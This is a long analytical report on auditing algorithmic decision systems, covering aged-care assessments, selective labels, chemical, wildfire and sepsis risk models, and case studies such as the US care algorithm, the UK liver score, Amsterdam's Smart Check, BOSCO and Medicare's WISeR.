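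In November 2026, a Senate committee went further in an interim report on Support at Home. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change in the law so that people can intervene at the point of assessment. According to Head Topics, senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need. Senators from the governing Labor party did not comment on the recommendations, and the final report is due in November 2027. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has already passed a bill to restore human decisions and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

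The override that Anderson recommends would help people who are too ill or too tired to pursue a review, because the assessor could act before they received a wrong decision. But "clinically inappropriate" is a broad test, and assessors who used to disagree about how much care people needed would probably disagree about when the algorithm was wrong. Some of the old regional differences could return. The exceptional-circumstances route would protect consistency better, but the department would be deciding from a file, whereas the assessor had met the person. Allowing overrides only for documented facts, as suggested earlier, would be a compromise, and a better one if the department published how often each organisation used them.

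### Disagreements that nobody counts

The Australian case strongly supports the arguments for human oversight that do not depend on accuracy. An older person can speak to an assessor for three hours, but the assessor cannot act on anything the algorithm leaves out. The delegate is legally the decision-maker but cannot change the algorithm's result. If a woman with a degenerative illness asks why she got level 3, the delegate can answer only that the tool produced it. Even a delegate who notices a mistake in the result has to approve it, so the problem is different from the automation bias that worries Green.

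Whether overrides would make these decisions more accurate remains untested. Nobody has published a comparison of the levels assessors would have chosen with those the algorithm chose, or checked which better predicted the care people turned out to need. Assessors may be right in most cases where they disagree with the algorithm, or they may resemble the American bail judges, most of whom did worse than their algorithm when they overruled it.

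The case also does not refute Santoro's proposal to set limits in advance instead of relying on overrides, because his proposal includes testing a system before it takes effect and monitoring its results. Australia took away the assessors' discretion without publishing evidence that it had done either. Its experience is a warning against setting limits without testing and monitoring, but it provides little evidence of how well the full proposal would work.

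Outside scrutiny had an effect. Within about six months of announcing his investigation, the Ombudsman had documented failures that the department had not corrected on its own, and the department published its rules shortly before he reported. But he investigated the department's conduct, and an audit of its algorithm's accuracy will have to wait for the independent review.

The department could start collecting some of the missing evidence now. At the April hearing, its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The software already has an override function that asks for a reason. The department could let assessors enter the level they would have chosen, and their reason, without changing anybody's funding. If assessors did this before seeing the algorithm's result, the department would soon know how often they differ from the algorithm, in which direction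 and for which kinds of people. Clinicians could then reassess a random sample of the disputed cases without knowing which level came from the assessor and which from the algorithm.

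## Can anyone tell whether a hazard rating was right?

A hazard rating is usually harder to check than a home-care decision because it is a prediction. Clinicians who doubt a home-care decision can visit the person again and see how she is coping. With a hazard rating, the event it predicts may be rare or decades away, or it may never happen because somebody heeded the warning.

Suppose an insurer thinks a house has a 1% chance of burning in a wildfire each year. The house then has about a 90% chance of still standing after ten years. If the true risk were one in 500 a year, that chance would be 98%, so one house's survival is almost no evidence for either figure. Checking a thousand houses helps less than it would if they burned independently, because one fire can destroy many of them. The Marshall Fire destroyed almost 1,100 homes in Boulder County, Colorado, on 30 December 2021, according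 to a local official's testimony in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1182 Risk Model Use in Property Insurance Policies* (2025). In a test of a wildfire model, those losses should count as closer to one event than to 1,100 separate ones.

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after somebody breathes it in, so a regulator who waits to see whether a substance is dangerous will find out too late to protect the people who worked with it.

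A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. If hospital staff respond quickly to software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the software may look less accurate because fewer patients become seriously ill.

Some ratings concern a danger that already exists, such as a leaking gas pipe. An inspector can tell whether such a rating was right by visiting the site, but inspectors visit only some sites.

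### Outcomes that appear only where somebody looks

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "leak found", and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had already studied a version of it called verification bias. If doctors take biopsies only from people whose scans look suspicious, nobody counts the tumours in people whose scans look normal, so the scan seems to miss fewer tumours than it does.

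In the earlier example, suppose inspectors visit only the 585 flagged sites and find the 90 real dangers there. The agency would calculate that the system caught 90 out of 90 dangers, or 100%, because it doesn't know about the 10 at sites the system didn't flag. The true figure is 90%, but the agency would get 100% no matter how many dangers the system missed.

Retraining can preserve the error. Suppose the system gives low scores to people who report "fumes" instead of "gas". Inspectors never visit those sites, so the agency has no record of a "fumes" report that led to a confirmed hazard, and a model trained on its records can't learn that such reports matter. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in child welfare, policing, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it turned down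 would have repaid.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate what inspectors would have found in uninspected cases by giving more weight to inspected cases that resemble them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which the available data give a single answer. Every kind of report must have some chance of an inspection, which is not true if nobody ever visits a "fumes" site. Among reports with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to inspect must also be unrelated to the danger. A clerk breaks that condition if she sends an inspector because she hears fear in a caller's voice. She may well be right to do so, but the reports she passes over are then safer than inspected ones that look identical on file, and a weighted estimate will exaggerate the number of missed hazards. When decision-makers use facts that the records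 lack, analysts may be able to give only a range. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact.

### How many unflagged reports to inspect

Random inspection avoids the problem because neither the system's score nor a clerk's hunch determines which sites get a visit. But it takes a lot of visits. Ten missed hazards lie among the 9,415 unflagged reports. If inspectors visit *n* of those sites at random, the chance that they find none of the ten is about

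(1 − *n* ÷ 9,415)¹⁰

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten hazards, the agency has to sample about 2,440 of the unflagged reports, which is more than a quarter of them. At four hours a site, the visits would take one inspector more than five years, and on average they would uncover only two or three of the hazards.

Finding no hazards in a smaller sample offers little reassurance. If inspectors make 300 random visits and find none, the system could still have missed about 92 hazards among the 9,415 reports. With more than that, the inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Since the system caught 90 hazards, it could be missing about half of all hazards even if the agency truthfully reports that it checked 300 unflagged reports and found no mistakes.

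The system's own scores can reduce the number of inspections needed to find missed hazards. If eight of the ten missed hazards are among the 1,000 unflagged reports with the highest scores, a random sample of about 310 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the agency also visits a random 84 of the other 8,415, in case some hazards have low scores, each hazard found in the high-scoring group adds about three to the estimated total, and each one found in the low-scoring group adds about 100. Because a single low-scoring hazard can change the estimate that much, the agency should publish a range instead of one number.

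### Chemicals: right about the evidence or right about the world

The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), first published in 2003, sorts substances by the harm they can do. It covers physical hazards such as explosions, health hazards such as cancer, and damage to the environment. Many countries have written the GHS into law, though it isn't binding on its own. Typically, the supplier gathers the existing evidence, compares it with the criteria for each hazard, and prints the resulting symbols and warnings on the label. The class describes the harm a substance can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone, so a poison has the same class in a sealed drum as in an open cup.

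The main criterion for poisoning by a single swallowed dose is the amount that kills about half of the test animals, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

| Category | Lethal dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 |
| 5 (not used in every country) | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 |

A supplier can often calculate the category of a mixture. If the mixture is one toxic ingredient in water, its lethal dose is the ingredient's lethal dose divided by the ingredient's share of the mixture. An ingredient with a lethal dose of 100 mg/kg is in category 3, but a 10% solution of it has an estimated lethal dose of 1,000 mg/kg and is in category 4.

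Anyone can check that arithmetic, and a laboratory can repeat the animal test. But two tests of the same substance may give different doses, so a substance near 300 mg/kg could end up in either of two categories. And no one can ethically test whether the dose for rats also holds for people.

The cancer categories depend on how strong the evidence is. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, 1B for those presumed to, mostly because of animal studies, and 2 for those suspected of it. A regulator may correctly class a substance as "suspected" today and learn in 30 years that it is harmless. An auditor therefore needs to decide whether to check a rating against the evidence available at the time or against the substance's actual effects.

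Predictive models estimate a substance's toxicity by comparing its chemical structure with those of substances already tested in laboratories. They are faster than animal tests, spare animals and can cover untested substances. They are least reliable for substances outside their applicability domain, meaning substances unlike those in their training data. For example, a model trained mostly on solvents may produce a high-confidence but worthless estimate of a pesticide's toxicity.

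*Building trust in the integration of artificial intelligence into chemical risk assessment* (Gant, Boxall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 workshop held by ECETOC, a research body that chemical companies fund. Participants listed more than 50 uses of AI but considered only a few of these to be mature, reliable and acceptable to regulators, such as analysing images of tissue and predicting physical properties. They described predicting toxic effects as a work in progress. These were participants' opinions rather than test results, and the models may have improved since.

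Gant and colleagues suggest testing each model on substances already known to be toxic or harmless. If it gets these wrong, nobody should rely on its other answers. Getting them right is weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because well-known substances are the most likely to be in its training data. The workshop also wanted companies to publish their data and methods wherever a model's output could affect the public, and an accepted outside body to monitor them. A company that uses a model only to choose which substances to develop would need little outside supervision, since it would bear the consequences of any mistake itself.

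Generative models can produce predictions that look like test results. AnimalGAN, one such model, was trained on laboratory results from 6,442 rats that had received 110 substances. It generated results for 28 substances from another database, which Gant and colleagues call indistinguishable from the real ones. Such data might spare many animals. But if a supplier passed them off as experimental results, a regulator would unknowingly be checking one model's prediction against another's. Gant and colleagues think existing rules on laboratory record-keeping could help prove that an experiment took place, but that those rules need a review.

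ReadyAI, a European project that runs until 2029, is developing a score for how ready a model is for regulators to use. *Advancing the implementation of artificial intelligence in regulatory frameworks* (2026) lists the score's four main criteria: carefully prepared data, protection against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere), explanations that regulators can follow, and a measure of uncertainty. The last is the most useful for checking a single rating. If a model predicts a lethal dose of 280 mg/kg but gives a plausible range of 90 to 900, the regulator can see that category 3 and category 4 are both possible. A high readiness score would be a reason to trust a model's ratings in general, but couldn't show that any particular one was right. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act is expected to treat AI for chemical risk assessment as high-risk, though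 the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention it.

### Wildfire: what a homeowner can see and dispute

Insurers use two main kinds of wildfire software. A property score ranks homes by features such as slope, wind, nearby vegetation and roof material, often taken from maps and aerial photographs. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible fire seasons and estimates the losses. If simulated fires reach a house once in 500 years and cause damage averaging 80% of its $500,000 rebuilding cost, the expected loss is $800 a year (500,000 × 0.8 ÷ 500). No actual year's loss is likely to match that average, because the house will lose nothing in almost every year and may be destroyed if a fire reaches it.

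According to Hall & Evans' *New wildfire and catastrophe risk model transparency requirements* (2025), Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, doubted that the model most insurers used gave accurate scores and planned a bill to require accuracy. Hall & Evans is a law firm that worked with insurers on amendments. The resulting law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires insurers to give the commissioner their model and a justification for every factor that affects prices, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Insurers must also take account of work that reduces the danger, either in the model or through discounts. The law's sponsors said in EIN Presswire's *Law to Save Coloradans Money on Property Insurance Goes Into Effect* (2026) that some owners had paid for such work and received no discount.

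Insurers that use a score to set prices or refuse renewals must tell each homeowner:

- the score, the range of possible scores and where the home falls within it
- the main features of the property that influenced the score
- how each protective measure could change the score
- which discounts are available and how to appeal

CBS Colorado's *New state law aimed at ensuring Colorado homeowners get credit* reports that insurers had until 1 October 2026 to notify homeowners of their scores.

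An owner who thinks the score is inaccurate can appeal to the insurer with evidence of protective work on the property or in the neighbourhood. The insurer must acknowledge the appeal within ten days and decide it within 30. If the insurer refuses, the commissioner can ask for the papers, but the law creates no independent appeal. In practice, the appeal mostly lets owners correct the inputs. An owner can prove that she has replaced a wooden roof, but she can't check whether the model gives roofs the right weight, because the model remains a trade secret. The law also gives her no clear way to dispute how the model treats slope or wind.

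The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to the original bill in written testimony to the Colorado General Assembly, arguing that factors in complex models interact so much that insurers can't readily separate their effects. This is a real difficulty, because clearing brush might matter a lot beside a wooden wall and little beside a stone one, so no single figure for its benefit would apply to every house. But an owner only needs to know the difference it would make to their own house, which an insurer could find and report by running the model again for that house without the brush.

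The association also said that owners cannot control some of the most predictive factors, including wind, slope and distance to other high-risk areas. Owners might therefore spend money on work that barely changes their risk. That is a good reason to tell them how much each measure would help, as the final law requires. Another objection was that applicants to five companies would get five different scores, but that is more a problem with the scores than with the bill. Different scales may explain part of the variation, but if one company ranks a house among the safest in the state and another ranks it among the most dangerous, at least one of them is badly wrong.

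The association also warned about the cost of unlimited appeals, especially for small insurers. Legislators later removed most commercial property from the bill, and a regional insurance information group welcomed the law when it took effect.

California already had a similar rule on wildfire scores, Regulation 2644.9. Actuarial Review's *Wildfire model legislation spreading to Colorado* describes it as a precedent. According to Insurance Business' *Colorado lawmakers consider bill requiring insurer transparency on wildfire risk models*, California finalised further rules in November 2024 that let insurers use forward-looking models. Insurers had previously based the catastrophe part of their prices on average past losses. The state's insurance department can now review a catastrophe model, with help from outside specialists, before insurers rely on it to justify their prices. Reviewers can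 examine the assumptions, compare simulated fires with past ones, and test how much changing one assumption affects the results. But they can't check a one-in-500-year estimate against the historical record, because there aren't 500 years of data on fires in today's climate and suburbs.

### Sepsis: an answer that depends on the definition

Hospitals find out within days whether a patient has become seriously ill, but that doesn't always show whether a sepsis alert was right. No single test detects sepsis, so researchers infer it from a combination of signs and treatments.

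Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, sells software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and perfect software would achieve 1. According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic's model achieved 0.63 in the 2021 study. At the alert threshold used there, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right.

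Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

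The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study that counted only the scores from before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement on the original's 0.65 to 0.84 for the same visits. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

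The 60% leaves out some of the patients who became ill fastest. The software can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The software therefore caught only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases (0.6 × 0.7), though some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.

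Selective labels also affect the figures. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had cultured a sample, such as blood, to look for infection and had given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated counted as not having it, even if she died of it. An alert can also help create the label that confirms it, because a doctor who sees the alert may order a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, since the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when hospitals switched to the second version. But those hospitals had already used alerts from the original version, so the comparison can't show how much alerts in general influence the labels.

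Dutta and colleagues avoided that influence by running the second version on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group without showing staff the scores. They then compared the scores with three widely used definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
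| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

With the same software and the same patients, Sepsis-3 produces about two and a half times as many cases as SEP-1. The definition also changes which figure looks best, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either an AUROC of 0.94 under SEP-1 or the highest share of correct alerts under Sepsis-3. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before seeing the results, as an auditor should with any criterion.

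The second version's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. They conclude that the software works about as well before doctors recognise sepsis as afterwards, but their results are more mixed than that.

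An accurate alert may also fail to help the patient. In a before-and-after study cited by Dutta and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. Dutta and colleagues caution that staff may have started to record milder cases, in patients likely to survive anyway. A trial could test whether the alerts themselves reduced deaths by showing them for a random half of patients, as the Copenhagen trial did for cardiac arrest, and counting all deaths.

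### Substitutes for the missing facts

When nobody can observe the outcome that matters, checkers have to rely on something else.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | What a substance or material does under controlled conditions | How often those conditions occur outside |
| Past events | Whether the system would have ranked known cases correctly | How it will handle new conditions, or cases nobody recorded |
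| Expert panels | Whether informed people find a rating reasonable | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Agreement between models | Cases where at least one model must be wrong | That the models are right when they agree |
| Random inspection | How many present dangers the system misses | Whether a future event will happen |

Past events are a fair test only if they had no influence on the model. A regulator could ask a developer to build a wildfire model from data up to November 2021, then check whether it gave higher scores to the homes that burned in the Marshall Fire than to neighbouring homes that survived. This would be a good test of whether the model can predict which homes burn once a fire arrives, but it would reveal very little about how often fires arrive. To check that, the regulator would need data from many places over many years.

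Expert judgement can supply labels for cases that nobody followed up. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines recorded outcomes with expert judgements in cases where those judgements are consistent. In simulations based on child-welfare screening, the method usually did better than the alternatives when some outcomes were missing. But experts can be consistently wrong. If every inspector dismisses reports of "fumes", the model may learn that fumes are safe. Expert panels are more useful if their members see the raw evidence without the system's rating, and if some cases have known answers, so that the panel's error rate can be measured.

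Agreement between models is the cheapest substitute and probably the weakest. If two models each miss 10% of real dangers and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they learned from the same flawed records, they may miss the same 10%, and their agreement will make people more confident in the wrong ratings. Disagreement is more informative, because a regulator can start by examining the houses or chemicals that the models rated differently.

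Random inspection is the best answer to selective labels when the danger already exists, as with leaking pipes and unsafe walls. For a wildfire score, an inspector can confirm that the roof is metal, but not that the house will survive a fire. Spreading the visits over time makes the cost easier to bear but delays the findings. At 50 random visits a month, an agency that misses hazards at the rate in the example would need nearly five years for a 95% chance of finding a missed hazard, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. Twenty similar agencies that use the same product could reach the same chance in about three months by pooling their results.

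## Do audits find errors, and are the errors then fixed?

An audit protects people only if somebody acts on what it finds. Outsiders or officials have closely examined a handful of well-known systems that allocate care, organs and money. They nearly always found something wrong, but some of the systems' owners made changes within months, while others had made none years later.

### Healthcare costs as a stand-in for need

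Hospitals across the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. As described earlier, the algorithm was flawed because it treated the cost of people's healthcare as a measure of how much care they needed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, measured the effect of this flaw at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, the data behind the scores, and the patients' medical records. They also knew that the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

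The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed the algorithm.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Suppose a hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000 to the programme, and a white patient with four chronic illnesses just qualifies. A Black patient with four chronic illnesses might have a predicted cost of about $8,200 and would have to become sicker to qualify. At the score that qualified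 patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the bias was, but no hospital made that change.

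After Obermeyer and colleagues told the algorithm's manufacturer what they had found, it repeated the analysis on its own records of almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same data and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include the improvement in a future version. The 84% was calculated from past records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals changed their software or how many more patients received help.

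Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the algorithm's owner, in the week the study appeared. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, because New York law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers could not order the company to do this and depended on its cooperation.

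Doctors had done little to correct the bias. They decided whether to enrol patients whose scores were high but not high enough to qualify automatically, and they could see those patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to be the most ill would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depends on other things, such as where a patient lives, so these figures don't reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

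### A liver score that counts only five years

The UK's liver-transplant score has improved some results but may disadvantage younger patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used the score since March 2018 to offer livers from brain-dead donors. The aims are to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would survive with a transplant than without one, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

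The scheme did well by its own measures. Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that in the scheme's first two years fewer patients died while waiting and survival after a transplant did not get worse. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may have helped.

The score disadvantages younger patients because it counts only the first five years after a transplant, a limit set because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. For example, a woman of 30 might live two years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a man of 65 might live one year without and ten with.

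| | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained in total | 38 | 9 |
| Years gained within the five-year limit | 3 | 4 |

The man ranks higher, although the woman would gain over four times as many years.

Researchers outside NHS Blood and Transplant tested how age affects the score by calculating it for patients at one UK transplant unit. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes their conclusion that the score predicts more benefit for some older patients who are not ill enough to join the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

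NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected the score before. It updated the underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It also made a change to help people with liver cancer, after monitoring showed that the scheme had unintentionally disadvantaged them. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether that change had worked. They also asked for independent experts to review the calculation, and for the score to include quality of life. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited over three years and had become too ill to work by the second year.

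NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. Its medical director for transplantation, Manas (2025), announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the study that found the score favoured older patients, so his appointment is an encouraging sign that the organisation listened to its critics. But Manas did not say what would change.

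An audit can show the effects of the five-year limit, but it can't settle the ethical question of whether a longer limit would be fair. A longer limit would move livers from older patients to younger ones. Using patients' quality of life to set priorities would raise a similar question about fairness to people who are in less distress but closer to death.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

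Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud, and tested it for bias before it had affected many people. Although the model did not use applicants' nationality, gender or age, in tests on past cases it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers changed the weights given to the training cases, and the gap shrank.

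In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on new applications for a few months. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Some of that reversal may have been chance, since a short pilot yields few cases in each group. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* unusually good access, and in 2025 they published a detailed reconstruction.

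Smart Check is a good reason to test a repaired model on new cases. If Amsterdam had relied on the tests with old data, it would have introduced the model as fair. The city deserves credit for stopping, but caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and their choices may be biased too.

### Seven years to see the code of an electricity subsidy

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Government software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify by comparing their details with official records. It applies legal rules on matters such as income, family size and pensions rather than making predictions, so anyone who knows the rules and the applicant's circumstances can tell whether a refusal was right.

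Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, had made an online tool that told people whether they were entitled to the discount. Some people who seemed to qualify then reported that BOSCO had refused them. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code, to find out where the program departed from the law. The government refused, citing intellectual property and later security, and two courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. The court recognised a public interest in checking how the state's programs apply the law, especially when they decide who receives social benefits.

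People had therefore spotted the refusals from the results alone, years before the ruling. The code should help Civio find rarer errors that nobody has complained about, and work out whether a wrong refusal came from the program or from the official records. To check a refusal from 2018, Civio would need the version of the code in use then.

The ruling was about access to information. The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone, or order the government to correct the program or pay back lost discounts. A family that missed out on the discount in 2018 would still have to pursue its own claim.

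### Medicare's paid gatekeepers

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, has a problem with waste. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, rose by nearly 700% in two years. In January 2026 Medicare introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Doctors there must ask a private company for approval first if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, including skin substitutes and steroid injections for back pain. The companies use AI to assess the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

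EFF asked the agency that runs Medicare for the companies' contracts, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy and bias. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, it sued on 25 March 2026 because the agency had not answered. In September EFF published about 1,000 pages that the agency had released because of the lawsuit. They show that:

- one request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to reply within 72 hours
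- two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved
- Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready

The records also show that the companies earn money from requests they refuse, unless the patient wins an appeal. In *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that the companies receive up to 25% of the savings and that Medicare's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

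At 25%, a company would earn $250 for refusing a $1,000 injection and nothing for approving it. Medicare says it discourages wrong refusals by linking payment to the quality of the companies' decisions, but a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%, so the company would still earn at least $225. An appeal is a stronger deterrent because the company loses the whole fee, but only if the patient is well enough and persistent enough to appeal.

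The programme exists to refuse unnecessary treatment, so neither the number of refusals nor the incentive shows how many refusals were wrong. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a study in which use of the 13 services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states, but the researchers could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. Finding out would take a blind clinical review of randomly chosen requests, like the one suggested for Australia's home-care decisions.

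On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages of records. EFF wrote in its September report that important questions about the companies' AI remained unanswered. The lawsuit has so far revealed more evidence of bad management than of bad software.

In the first three months, Medicare asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct their failures. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that Medicare later ordered Virtix to submit such a plan because it had missed its deadlines. Both steps came before EFF published any records, so they are evidence of the agency's own monitoring rather than of the lawsuit's effect. They dealt more with lateness than with wrong refusals.

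Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. Some members of Congress have introduced resolutions to repeal it. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services Medicare could add to it in later years, and a delay of 83 days would be far more dangerous for patients who need those services.

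### Which Universal Credit claims to review

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing to help select benefit claims for staff to review for mistakes or fraud. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department stresses that staff make every decision about a claim, but being chosen for a review can itself be stressful. The department also wants to keep the model's criteria partly secret, and a claimant who doesn't know why the model chose her can't easily show that the choice was a mistake.

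The department argues that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This argument is stronger than the Spanish government's. BOSCO applies public rules, and understanding them only helps people claim what the law gives them. But a fraudster who knew what leads the Universal Credit model to flag a claim could try to avoid it, for example by reporting slightly different savings. The argument is much weaker for facts that claimants can't easily change, such as their age or a disability.

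An auditor could examine the criteria in confidence, as with suppliers' trade secrets, and publish only how often the model wrongly selects people from different groups. There is good reason to check, because the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says the department's previous tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK.

According to the same group, staff find a payment error in only 21% of reviews. The department replies that these reviews have saved £1.7 billion. A better model could help both the department and claimants by letting staff find the same number of errors with fewer reviews. To measure this, the department could also review some claims chosen at random and compare how many errors staff find in those and in the claims the model selects. Even if the model raised the share from 21% to 30%, seven in ten of the people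 it selected would be reviewed without any error being found.

### What access the auditors needed, and who could order a repair

The Universal Credit trial is too recent to compare, but the other five cases have run long enough to show how their flaws were discovered.

| System | What exposed the problem | How long it had affected people | Who could require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US care algorithm | Comparing scores with medical records | About six years after the earliest scores in the study | State regulators, and hospitals as customers |
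| Liver score | Calculating scores for real patients | Over seven years by the end of the review | NHS Blood and Transplant |
| Smart Check | The city's own tests | A few months, in a pilot | The city |
| BOSCO | Comparing refusals with the law | About a year before Civio's request, and eight before the ruling | The government, and courts in individual cases |
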